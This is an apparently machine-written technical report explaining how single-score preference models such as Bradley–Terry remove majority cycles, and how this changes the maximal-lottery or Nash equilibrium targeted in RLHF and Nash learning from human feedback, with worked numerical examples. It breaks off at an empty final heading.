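# How Bradley–Terry and other transitive preference models remove cycles before an equilibrium is computed

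## Pairwise preferences, cycles and maximal lotteries

Developers train language models partly on human judgements of their output, usually pairwise comparisons in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A learning algorithm turns many such picks into a numerical model of what people prefer, and further training then moves the language model towards responses that this preference model rates highly. The standard version of this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When annotators disagree, fitting the preference model both measures their preferences and determines how conflicting judgements combine, so Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat it as a problem in the theory of voting.

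The Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785 how majority preferences can form a cycle, with a first option preferred to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. No ranking fits such a pattern. One solution is to choose at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or mixture of options wins against the choice on average. This is called the maximal lottery, and several recent alignment methods aim for it, but they compute it from a fitted preference model. The most widely used model, Bradley–Terry, gives each response a single score, which puts the responses in order and removes any cycles in the data before the lottery is computed.

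### Probabilities, margins and log-odds

For a fixed prompt and a finite set of responses, the pairwise preference probability P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers response y to response y′ in a single comparison. If every annotator has a complete ranking of the responses, this is the share of annotators who rank y above y′, which is how *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) constructs it. P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to one, and y "beats" y′ when P(y ≻ y′) is above one half.

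The margin is twice the probability minus one, so 60% becomes 0.2, a tie becomes 0 and unanimity becomes 1. The log-odds, log(P/(1−P)), are also 0 at a tie but grow without limit as the preference approaches certainty. The natural scale is the margin for the game that defines the maximal lottery and the log-odds for Bradley–Terry. The two always have the same sign, so they give the same winner for each pair and differ only in how much a strong preference counts.

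The rest of this report uses one example, in which annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70%, and C to A 90%.

| Comparison | Probability | Margin | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| B over C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| C over A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.20 |

### How consistent people produce a cycle

A cycle is a set of options in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability above one half. A cycle can appear even when each voter's preferences are consistent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three voters and three colours. Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green. Bob ranks green, red, blue. Carla ranks blue, green, red. Ana and Bob put red above blue, Ana and Carla put blue above green, and Bob and Carla put green above red. Each colour wins one contest and loses the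 other by two votes to one, so whichever colour is proposed, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option with probability above one half. The three colours have no Condorcet winner. If there are no cycles or ties, majority comparisons rank the options, and *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) calls it plausible that the top option should win. A Condorcet winner can also exist when the options below it form a cycle. When there are cycles, it is useful to look at the top cycle, the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that option. In both the colour example and the example with A, B and C, it contains all three options.

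People with consistent rankings can produce a cycle only up to a certain strength. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the statements "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A", so across a population of rankings the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Ana, Bob and Carla reach this limit, with two thirds for each pair. The running example exceeds it, since 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.2. A single group of people with fixed opinions could produce those numbers only if at least a fifth of them held the whole cycle. Otherwise, the mix of people, or their standards, would have to change from pair to pair. The example's uneven numbers make the arithmetic easy to follow, and the definitions below apply wherever the probabilities came from.

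Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, construct a cycle that arises even though everyone has the same preferences. Nine outputs are numbered 1 to 9, and everyone prefers the higher number. Three systems each choose with equal probability among three outputs. The system that produces 2, 4 or 9 wins five times in nine against the one that produces 1, 6 or 8. The 1-6-8 system wins five times in nine against the one that produces 3, 5 or 7, which in turn wins five times in nine against the 2-4-9 system. This cycle is among mixtures of outputs, not the outputs themselves, so an algorithm free to choose any output will choose 9. Bradley–Terry can represent this kind of cycle, but not a cycle among single responses.

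### The maximal lottery

A lottery is a probability distribution over the options. To compare lottery p with lottery q, draw one option from each and look up the margin between the two. The average of that margin over many draws is

Σ p(i) q(j) M(i, j), summed over all options i and j,

where M(i, j) is the margin of i over j. The probability that p's draw wins is one half plus half of this average, as Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, spell out. A maximal lottery is a lottery whose average margin is never negative, whatever q is.

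In *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, Rivest and Shen (2010) describe the idea as a contest between two voting systems. Each system picks a winner, and the first system's payoff is the margin by which voters prefer its winner to the second's. This is a symmetric zero-sum game, in which both players have the same moves and one player's gain is the other's loss. The row player's payoffs for the running example are as follows.

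| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| **B** | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **C** | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |

Any lottery has an average margin of zero against itself, so no player can guarantee more than zero. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some lottery guarantees zero, and that lottery is maximal. When both players use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Linear programming finds it quickly. Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, Peter Fishburn worked out their theory in 1984, and others have since rediscovered them under different names. The maximal lottery is nearly always unique, because the margin matrices with more than one form a negligible set (Brandl and Brandt, 2021, *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*).

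Randomising helps here because every fixed choice usually loses to one of the others. A loses to C nine times in ten, C loses to B seven times in ten, and B, the safest of the three, loses to A six times in ten.

With three options in a cycle the equilibrium has a simple form. Write u for the margin of A over B, v for B over C and w for C over A, all positive. All three options must carry some weight. If C carried none, the best remaining choice would be A outright, since A beats B, and C would then beat the lottery; the same reasoning applies to leaving out A or B. Now, no option can have a positive average margin against an equilibrium lottery, while the average of those margins under the lottery's own weights is zero. So each option in use must have a margin of exactly zero:

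- for A: u·p(B) − w·p(C) = 0
- for B: v·p(C) − u·p(A) = 0
- for C: w·p(A) − v·p(B) = 0

These equations give p(A) : p(B) : p(C) = v : w : u. Each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two.

In the running example A gets weight in proportion to 0.4, B to 0.8 and C to 0.2. The total is 1.4, so the maximal lottery is A 2/7, B 4/7 and C 1/7. To check it, play each option against the mixture, counting a meeting with itself as a tie:

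- A wins 0.5 × 2/7 + 0.6 × 4/7 + 0.1 × 1/7 = 1/2
- B wins 0.4 × 2/7 + 0.5 × 4/7 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1/2
- C wins 0.9 × 2/7 + 0.3 × 4/7 + 0.5 × 1/7 = 1/2

No single option beats the mixture, and a blend of options only averages their results, so no blend beats it either.

The rule also reproduces an equilibrium that Munos and colleagues report for three types of annotator. Each type has one firm preference and is indifferent about the other two pairs. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂, which forms a cycle. The margin of each pair is then the population share of the type that has a preference about it. If type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other types 1/3 + ε/2 each, the rule gives y₃, the option outside type 1's pair, a weight of 1/3 − ε and the other two options 1/3 + ε/2 each.

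B takes more than half of the lottery, despite its modest win over C and its loss to A, because C beats A by a large margin. That margin makes C the obvious reply to anyone who plays A, and B beats C. If everyone preferred C to A, the weights would become A 1/4, B 5/8 and C 1/8, so C's probability would fall from 1/7 to 1/8 even though C had become stronger. Rivest and Shen list this failure of monotonicity among the method's properties and trace it to the three-option cycle.

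The lottery also depends on which options are present. In an example from *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), two out of three voters prefer the first of two options, so the lottery chooses it with certainty. Adding a third option that beats the first and loses to the second creates a balanced cycle, and the lottery then gives each option a probability of one third. Likewise, in the running example, A wins 60% of comparisons with B and gets probability 1 when they are the only options. Adding C raises B's probability from 0 to 4/7.

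A maximal lottery gives a Condorcet winner probability one, because the Condorcet winner would have a positive average margin against any lottery that put weight elsewhere. The size of the majority does not matter. Kim and colleagues object to this because, when two options have support of 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε, the equilibrium still gives the first probability one, and a slight shift in opinion moves all of it to the second. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, call an option that ties with some rivals and loses to none a weak Condorcet winner. Choosing such an option with certainty is still a maximal lottery, but there may be others.

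More generally, the lottery puts no weight outside the top cycle, a property that Rivest and Shen credit to Fishburn. Suppose a lottery has some weight inside the top cycle and some outside. Removing the outside part and rescaling the rest gives a lottery that ties with the inside part of the original and beats the outside part, so it beats the original. A lottery with all its weight outside loses to any member of the top cycle. A cycle below the top therefore does not change the lottery. If we add an option D that wins 51% of its comparisons against each of A, B and C, D gets all the weight, however strong the cycle among the other three. If D loses to all three, the lottery stays at 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. Provided a preference model gets the other comparisons right, its inability to represent cycles can affect the equilibrium only when there is a cycle at the top.

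One close pair can determine whether there is a cycle at the top. Khalaf and colleagues imagine two groups of users judging three systems. In the first group, system 1 beats both rivals and system 2 beats system 3, all by a margin of 0.6. The second group agrees except that system 3 beats system 1 by the same margin. If the groups are pooled with 55% of the weight on the first, system 1 wins 53% of its comparisons with system 3 and gets all the probability in the maximal lottery. If the first group has 45% of the weight, system 1 wins only 47% of those comparisons. This creates a cycle, and under the three-option rule system 1's probability falls to 10/21.

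### From comparisons to equilibrium

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback. This method first fits a preference model that takes two responses as input, then trains a language model towards the Nash equilibrium of the game that the preference model defines. Halpern and colleagues show that this equilibrium is the maximal lottery for a single prompt with finitely many candidate responses, provided the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is left out.

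RLHF normally uses a different preference model. Bradley–Terry, which dates from 1952 and underlies the Elo ratings of chess players, gives each option y a score r(y) and sets

P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The log-odds of a comparison are then just the difference between two scores. Suppose three options have scores 0, log 2 and log 9. The second beats the first with probability 2/3, the third beats the first with probability 9/10, and the third beats the second with probability 9/11, because log 9 − log 2 = log 4.5. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

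Fitting the model means choosing the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable. The likelihood is the product, over all comparisons, of σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). If annotators compared options i and j n(i, j) times and chose i in a fraction f(i, j) of them, the logarithm of the likelihood is

Σ n(i, j) · [f(i, j) · log σ(r(i) − r(j)) + (1 − f(i, j)) · log σ(r(j) − r(i))],

summed over pairs. The comparison frequencies n(i, j), how often each pair appears in the data, act as weights on the fit. When some set of scores reproduces the true probabilities, the model is correctly specified and more data brings the fit closer to the truth. When none does, as with the running example, the model is misspecified. More data then makes the fitted scores more stable without removing the error.

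The order of operations is as follows.

1. Annotators compare pairs of responses.
2. A learning algorithm fits a preference model to their choices.
3. The fitted probabilities, converted to margins, become the payoffs of the game.
4. A solver or a training procedure looks for the equilibrium of that game.

Khalaf and colleagues skip the second step when they evaluate language models on leaderboard data. They build the margins from raw win counts and enter a zero for any pair that nobody compared. This works with a fixed list of contestants. But a language model can write an effectively unlimited number of responses to a prompt, and Halpern and colleagues stress that human feedback covers only a sparse set of comparisons among them. The fitted model is needed to supply the missing probabilities.

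The annotators' choices therefore affect the equilibrium only through the fitted model. A model can express a cycle if it takes both responses as input or uses a preference embedding (a vector for each response). With such a model, the solver can still return the probabilities 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7 for A, B and C. If the second step fits a Bradley–Terry model instead, one response has the highest score, barring ties. That response is a Condorcet winner in the resulting game, so the solver correctly gives it probability one. A better solver would not help, because the second step has already replaced the 90% preference for C over A and the 60% preference for A over B with the model's own probabilities.

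## Why a single-score model always has a winner

The function σ in the Bradley–Terry model is increasing and equals one half at zero. These two properties guarantee a winner, and the proof takes four steps.

1. The fitted probability of i over j is σ(r(i) − r(j)), which is above one half exactly when r(i) is above r(j).
2. The fitted majority preferences therefore follow the order of the scores. A cycle would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), and no three numbers satisfy that.
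3. Let t be the option with the highest score, and suppose for now that no other option shares it. The model gives t a positive margin over every other option, so t is a Condorcet winner of the fitted game.
4. The only maximal lottery is therefore to choose t every time, since a Condorcet winner beats any lottery that puts weight elsewhere.

These steps hold for any set of comparisons. The comparisons determine which option is t, but unless options tie for the top score, the fitted model's maximal lottery puts all its probability on t.

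In the running example, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) uses the same two figures, from which Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C with probability 0.778. (The odds multiply: 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, and 3.5/4.5 = 0.778.) But the annotators prefer A to C only 10% of the time. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the general test. Scores can reproduce a full table of probabilities if and only if, for every three options, the log-odds taken in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) add up to zero. In the running example they add up to about 3.45. In any three-option cycle all three log-odds are positive, so their sum cannot be zero.

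### Other single-score models

The proof requires only that σ make the higher-scoring option more likely to win. Thurstone's model, which treats the perceived quality of each option as its score plus normally distributed noise, replaces σ with a different S-shaped curve, and the same four steps still hold. They also hold for Elo ratings in general, which *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes as making the win probability an increasing function of the rating difference. The function that converts score differences into probabilities is called a link function, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts the transitivity that link functions impose as a decisive disadvantage of most theoretical work on the subject. A different link function changes the size of the fitted margins and may change which option comes top when the model is misspecified, but there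 is still a top option or a group tied for the top.

If several options tie for the highest score, their margins are zero against each other and positive against every other option. Any lottery over the tied options is then maximal, and any lottery that puts weight on another option loses to each of the tied options. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) gives the same result in general form: when preferences are transitive, each player in equilibrium selects the highest-ranked option or options.

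### The balanced cycle

Exact ties are rare when a neural network fits scores to a finite sample, but a symmetric cycle produces them in principle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and each pair appears equally often in the data. The true margins are all 0.2, so the maximal lottery picks each option with probability one third.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that at the best-fitting Elo scores, each option's predicted win probabilities add up to the same total as its actual ones. The same condition determines the Bradley–Terry fit here. Every option wins 60% of the time against one rival and 40% against the other, so its total is 1. If the scores were unequal, the top-scored option would have a predicted probability of at least one half against both rivals and more than one half against at least one, so its total would exceed 1. The three scores must therefore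 be equal, which makes every fitted probability one half and every fitted margin zero. When every margin is zero, every lottery is maximal, including the one that picks each option a third of the time and the one that always picks A.

The strength of the cycle does not affect the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues use the example of rock, paper, scissors, where paper beats rock every time, yet all three receive equal ratings. A population that tossed a coin for every comparison would produce the same fitted model, so the scores alone cannot distinguish indifference from a perfect cycle.

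Something other than the preferences must then determine the answer. In alignment training, this is often the regulariser, a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy. A policy is a model's probability distribution over responses, and the reference is usually the language model before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. When every preference probability is one half, only the penalty varies, and each player minimises it by copying the reference policy. If that policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the equilibrium has the same probabilities. Without the penalty, nothing moves a self-play algorithm from its starting point, so that becomes its answer.

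In practice, noise usually breaks the tie. Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated 2,048 comparisons from Ana, Bob and Carla, whose rankings of three colours form a balanced cycle, and used them to train copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They trained one copy with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a reward model (a network that outputs the scores). It ended up naming a single colour with probability one, green in the run they report. They trained another with SPO, a self-play method from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that fits no reward model, and it named each colour about a third of the time. They expect the PPO copy to settle on one colour because randomness in training gives one option a slightly higher reward. A gap of 0.01 between the top two scores, which corresponds to a predicted win rate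 of 50.25%, is enough to give the leader all the probability. The experiment is synthetic, with three possible answers, so it is good evidence for the mechanism but little evidence of how often it matters.

A real imbalance can flip the outcome in the same way. Munos and colleagues describe a population with three types of annotator, each with one firm preference. When the three types are nearly equally common, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability close to one third. Under Bradley–Terry, if type 1 is slightly rarer than the others, y₁ gets the highest reward and a fully optimised policy always chooses it. If type 1 is slightly more common, the policy always chooses y₂.

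### When a consistent score exists

A single score cannot express a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a finite set of at least three responses with no ties, a reward consistent with the majority preferences exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. "Consistent" means only that whenever a majority prefers y to y′, y has the higher reward. The reward need not reproduce the size of the majority, such as 60% or 90%, and the theorem assumes no particular link function, so the result that a cycle rules out such a reward applies to every single-score model.

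Step 2 of the proof above covers one direction. For the other, suppose there are no cycles. We start at any response and keep moving to one that beats it, as long as one exists. This walk must stop, because there are finitely many responses and returning to an earlier one would complete a cycle. With no ties, the response where it stops beats all the others. We give that response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest. The resulting order agrees with every majority comparison. Liu and colleagues also show that checking three responses at a time is enough, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

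The theorem does not guarantee that fitting Bradley–Terry will find the consistent reward when one exists. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two annotators rank y₁ first, y₂ second and y₃ third, while three rank y₃ first, y₁ second and y₂ third. There is no cycle, and y₃ beats each of the others by three votes to two, yet the fitted reward is highest for y₁.

A cycle does not always make the true equilibrium a mixture. A response that beats every member of the cycle still gets all the weight, as option D did when it joined the running example. Liu and colleagues add the converse, that without ties, an equilibrium on a single response exists only when there is a Condorcet winner. A single-score model that ranked that winner first would get the equilibrium right but still get at least one comparison in the cycle wrong.

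### More data, larger networks and varying prompts

Collecting more comparisons does not restore the cycle, even though it brings the recorded win rates closer to the true ones. When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores depend only on each option's total win rate, and in the balanced cycle the true totals are equal. More data therefore shrinks the accidental gaps between scores, but any lead that remains still gives the top-scoring option all the probability in the lottery.

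Making a reward model larger does not remove this limit. Balduzzi and colleagues consider giving each player a vector of ratings and predicting results from the difference between weighted sums of those ratings. Each weighted sum is a single number, so the model reduces to ordinary Elo. A neural reward model with billions of parameters has the same limit if it outputs one number per response. The extra capacity may well help it score responses that no annotator has seen, but to express a cycle, the network has to use both responses together in a way that does not reduce to comparing two separate scores. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies Nash learning to diffusion models, works directly with pairwise probabilities for this reason.

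Reward models take the prompt as an input, so A can have the highest score for one prompt and B for another. Each prompt still has one ordering, and because a policy can respond differently to each prompt, each can be treated as a separate game with its own equilibrium. A model fully optimized this way might give varied answers across different prompts but the same answer each time a prompt is repeated.

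If the input also identified the annotator, the reward model could store the rankings of Ana, Bob and Carla separately. A developer who wanted one policy for all three would still have to combine them. The developer could average their scores for each colour, which gives each colour a single score again. Averaging their predicted probabilities for each pair instead can preserve the cycle, but the combined model then has no single score for each colour.

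### What self-play converges to

In self-play, a policy's responses are compared with each other, and the policy shifts towards those that win more often. In the simplest version without a penalty, each step multiplies the probability of response y by exp(η · P(y ≻ π)) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where π is the current policy, P(y ≻ π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π, and η is the step size.

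Suppose a Bradley–Terry model supplies the probabilities, and compare the top-scored response t with any other response j. Each step multiplies the ratio of their probabilities, π(t)/π(j), by

exp(η · [P(t ≻ π) − P(j ≻ π)]).

Because t has a higher score than j, the model gives t a better chance than j against every opponent, so the bracket is positive for any current policy. With finitely many responses, it stays above some fixed positive number. The ratio therefore grows without limit, and t ends up with all the probability, as long as the starting policy gave it some. With scores of 0, log 2 and log 9, equal starting probabilities and η = 1, the first step moves the policy to about 27%, 31% and 42%. Munos and colleagues note that in a game with a real cycle, the policy may instead circle around the equilibrium. This is one reason to average over past policies or add a penalty.

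With the KL penalty, each step also pulls the policy back towards the reference policy μ, as in the update that *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses. The process settles only where

π(y) is proportional to μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

This policy can be random even under Bradley–Terry, but the randomness comes from the penalty and the reference policy. As τ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on t. Liu and colleagues prove that when Bradley–Terry describes the preferences, ordinary RLHF and Nash learning both converge to the top-scored response in this limit. The same is true when the developer replaces preferences that don't follow Bradley–Terry with a fitted Bradley–Terry model, since both methods then use only the model's probabilities.

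Even where Bradley–Terry is exactly right, maximising the average score and maximising the chance of winning are guaranteed to agree only when the policy can put all its probability on the top response. Munos and colleagues give an example with the same three scores, 0, log 2 and log 9, and a rule that the policy must choose the lowest-scored option exactly twice as often as the highest-scored one. The largest average score under this rule is 0.73, from choosing the lowest two thirds of the time and the highest one third. Always choosing the middle option scores only 0.69, but it beats that mixture with probability 50/99, so it is the better policy by win rate.

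## Which option Bradley–Terry picks, and the case for that choice

A fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks the options, and the top one gets all the probability. That ranking depends on how often each option won and how often each pair appears in the data.

### The closest model that scores can express

Suppose annotators prefer i to j with probability p and the model gives this preference probability q. With unlimited data, the log-likelihood per comparison averages p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). It is highest when q equals p, and any other q falls short by

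p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This shortfall is the KL divergence of the fitted probability from the true one. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the scores with the smallest total divergence, weighting each pair by how often it is compared. If Bradley–Terry is correctly specified, that total is zero. If it is misspecified, the fit converges to the closest Bradley–Terry model by this weighted measure, so changing the comparison frequencies can change which model is closest.

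The divergence grows quickly when a model gives a low probability to something that happens often. Take the running example with each pair counted once. Scores that keep A over B at 60% and B over C at 70% imply that C beats A only 22% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. This error alone adds 1.05 to the divergence. Equal scores, which make every comparison a coin toss, give a total divergence of 0.47. The best possible scores, which Bradley–Terry picks, bring it down to 0.38, only about a fifth lower.

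To find the best scores, consider raising r(i) slightly. Each opponent j changes the log-likelihood at the rate n(i, j) · [f(i, j) − σ(r(i) − r(j))]. At the maximum these rates add up to zero, so for every option i

Σ n(i, j) · f(i, j) = Σ n(i, j) · σ(r(i) − r(j)), summed over opponents j.

The left side is the number of comparisons that i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. Statisticians call these the score equations because "score" is their term for the derivative of a log-likelihood. The log-likelihood is concave, so any scores that satisfy the equations are the best fit. If an option won every comparison, it has no finite best-fitting score, because a higher score always improves the fit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on squared scores to avoid this.

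Under the equations, an option that loses to every other option can never come first, whatever the comparison frequencies. If it did, the model would give it at least an even chance in each comparison, so its expected wins would be at least half of its comparisons, when in fact it won fewer. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner never comes last, though it can come second.

### Equal comparison frequencies give the Borda ranking

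When every pair appears equally often, n(i, j) cancels. Now add one half to both sides, as if i had also tied with itself. The right side becomes F(r(i)), where

F(x) = Σ σ(x − r(j)), summed over all options j.

F is the same increasing function for every option, so an option has a higher score exactly when its win probabilities have a higher total. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves the result this way. An option's Borda score is its average probability of being preferred to the others, so Bradley–Terry ranks the options by Borda score.

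The name comes from the Borda count, a voting rule in which each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that the Bradley–Terry and Borda rankings are equivalent under hidden context, their term for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and whether the instructions asked for helpful or harmless answers. The penalty they place on squared scores leaves the ranking unchanged, because it only adds another increasing term to F.

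The proof assumes that each option's score can take any value. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward restricted to a linear function of the response's features cannot reproduce the Borda rule. A large neural network is far less restricted, though it still uses the same parameters to score all responses and prompts.

In the running example the fit comes out as follows.

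| Option | Sum of win probabilities | Borda score | Fitted score | Weight in the true lottery | Weight in the fitted lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.35 | −0.413 | 2/7 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.138 | 4/7 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.275 | 1/7 | 1 |

C gets all the probability, although it has the smallest weight in the true maximal lottery and seven in ten annotators prefer B to C.

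The fitted model gives A a 37% chance against B, B a 47% chance against C, and C a 67% chance against A. Each figure is 23.4 percentage points below the true one. The three errors are equal because, under the score equations, if the model lowers A's predicted wins against B, it must raise A's predicted wins against C by the same number. That lowers C's predicted wins against A, and so on around the cycle. The fit therefore lowers all three probabilities by the same amount, until their log-odds add up to zero.

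Any ranking of three options in a cycle must contradict at least one majority. The order B, C, A would contradict only the 60% preference for A over B. Bradley–Terry ranks them C, B, A, which also contradicts the 70% preference for B over C, so its fitted probabilities for both preferences fall below one half.

C comes first because it beats A 90% of the time, which raises its average above B's even though it loses clearly to B. If that win rate fell to 79%, C's sum would drop to 1.09 and B would get all the probability instead.

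### An error without a cycle

Bradley–Terry can also pick the wrong option when there is no cycle, as in Liu and colleagues' five-annotator example. In another example, with one very large majority, A beats B and C 51% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always chooses A. The sums of win probabilities are 1.02 for A, 1.39 for B and 0.59 for C. With equal comparison frequencies, the fitted scores are 0.03, 0.56 and −0.59, so the fitted lottery always chooses B. The model gives B a 63% chance of beating A, but the true figure is 49%.

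One hundred people with consistent rankings can produce these numbers. Forty-one rank A first, B second and C third. Ten rank them A, C, B. The other 49 rank them B, C, A. A is the first choice of 51 people and the last choice of 49, while B is the first or second choice of 90.

The example violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. Here, A would have to beat C at least 90% of the time. When the condition holds, an option higher in the order does at least as well against every opponent as an option below it, so it also has the higher average. Tang and colleagues conclude that, with unlimited data and equal comparison frequencies, the fit then recovers the true order even if Bradley–Terry's probabilities are wrong. This isn't guaranteed when majorities merely agree with some ranking,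 as they do here.

### How comparison frequencies choose the winner

In the balanced cycle, where each of the three majorities is 60%, the scores are equal only because every pair is compared equally often. Suppose instead that the data contain 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of B with C, and only 10 of C with A.

A won 60 comparisons against B and 4 against C, so the fitted model must give it 64 expected wins. The fit gives A a 57.5% chance against B and a 64.7% chance against C, which adds up to 57.5 + 6.5 = 64 wins. B also has a 57.5% chance against C. A therefore ranks first and gets all the probability in the fitted lottery, while the true maximal lottery still gives each option one third.

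The errors again have to balance around the cycle, but now they are counted in wins. An error of about 2.5 wins is small in 100 comparisons but enough to reverse the result in 10, so the fit contradicts the preference for C over A, which has the least data. The fit ranks first whichever option lost in the rarely compared pair. That is A here, but it would be B if the rare pair were A and B, and C if it were B and C.

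Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove a general version of this result for Elo. After each game, Elo moves rating points from the loser to the winner, and it moves more when the result was less expected. The ratings stop drifting when every player's expected change is zero, which happens when the score equations hold with n(i, j) replaced by the probability that i and j meet. Hamilton and colleagues show that these ratings are unique, up to an added constant, as long as a chain of opponents connects every pair of players. They also show that at least two schedules of games lead to different final ratings unless the true log-odds are differences between scores.

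Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect everyone and no loops. On such a schedule the ratings can match every observed win rate exactly, and the difference between any two players is the sum of the log-odds along the path between them. The running example has three of these schedules:

- If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, A comes top, 1.25 above C.
- If they compare only B with C and C with A, B comes top.
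- If they compare only C with A and A with B, C comes top.

Any of the three options can therefore win under the same preferences. Hamilton and colleagues describe this as an effect of intransitivity, but their condition covers every table whose log-odds are not additive, including tables without a cycle. In the 51–49 example, annotators who compared A with B and A with C, but never B with C, would put A first.

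Tang and colleagues give an example in which preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but Bradley–Terry still ranks the players incorrectly. The true order of the five players is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Player 1 has a 99% chance of beating anyone else. Player 2 has a 60% chance of beating player 3 and a 70% chance of beating player 4. Against player 5, player 3 has a 99% chance of winning, but player 4 has only a 51% chance. The only games played are 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 3 against 5, and 4 against 5, all equally often. The fitted scores for players 1 through 5 are 5.48, 0.89, 4.60, 0.04 and 0, which place player 3 above player 2.

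Player 3 scores far above player 2 because it plays only player 5 and nearly always wins. Player 2 would beat player 5 just as often, but the two never play each other. Player 2's score comes instead from a modest advantage over player 4, which is barely better than player 5. The model gives player 3 a 98% chance of beating player 2, but the true chance is 40%.

Tang and colleagues also simulated 10,000 games on this schedule and resampled them 100 times to get intervals for the scores. Player 2's interval ran from 0.72 to 1.17 and player 3's from 4.18 to 4.68, so the usual check for statistical uncertainty would have supported the wrong order. Player 1, a Condorcet winner, still comes top, so the equilibrium is right. Without player 1, the equilibrium computed from the same games would put all the probability on player 3 instead of player 2.

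Real comparison data are uneven too. Tang and colleagues examined about 1.5 million votes comparing 129 language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. The ratings of paired models had a correlation of 0.37, so strong models met strong opponents more often than they would have by chance. The site, now called Arena, ranks models by a maximum-likelihood Bradley–Terry fit, typically using tens to hundreds of votes per pair (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*).

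In alignment training, a language model usually determines how often each pair of responses is compared. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, in which a single model writes both responses to a prompt. If the model draws them independently, the chance of comparing i with j is the product of their probabilities. Tang and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by average win rate, with each opponent weighted by how often it appears. The top-scored response is therefore the one most likely to beat a response drawn from the same model.

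This makes the winner depend heavily on how often the model already gives each response. Suppose it gives one of the three responses in the running example 80% of the time and the other two 10% each.

| Most common response | Weighted win rate of A | Weighted win rate of B | Weighted win rate of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.80 | C |
| B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.38 | A |
| C | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.52 | B |

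In every row, Bradley–Terry picks the response that beats the old favourite. Suppose a developer fully optimises a policy against the fitted scores, collects new comparisons from that policy with a little variety in its answers, and fits the scores again. Repeating this process would move the policy from A to C, then to B, then back to A.

### The case for the Borda winner

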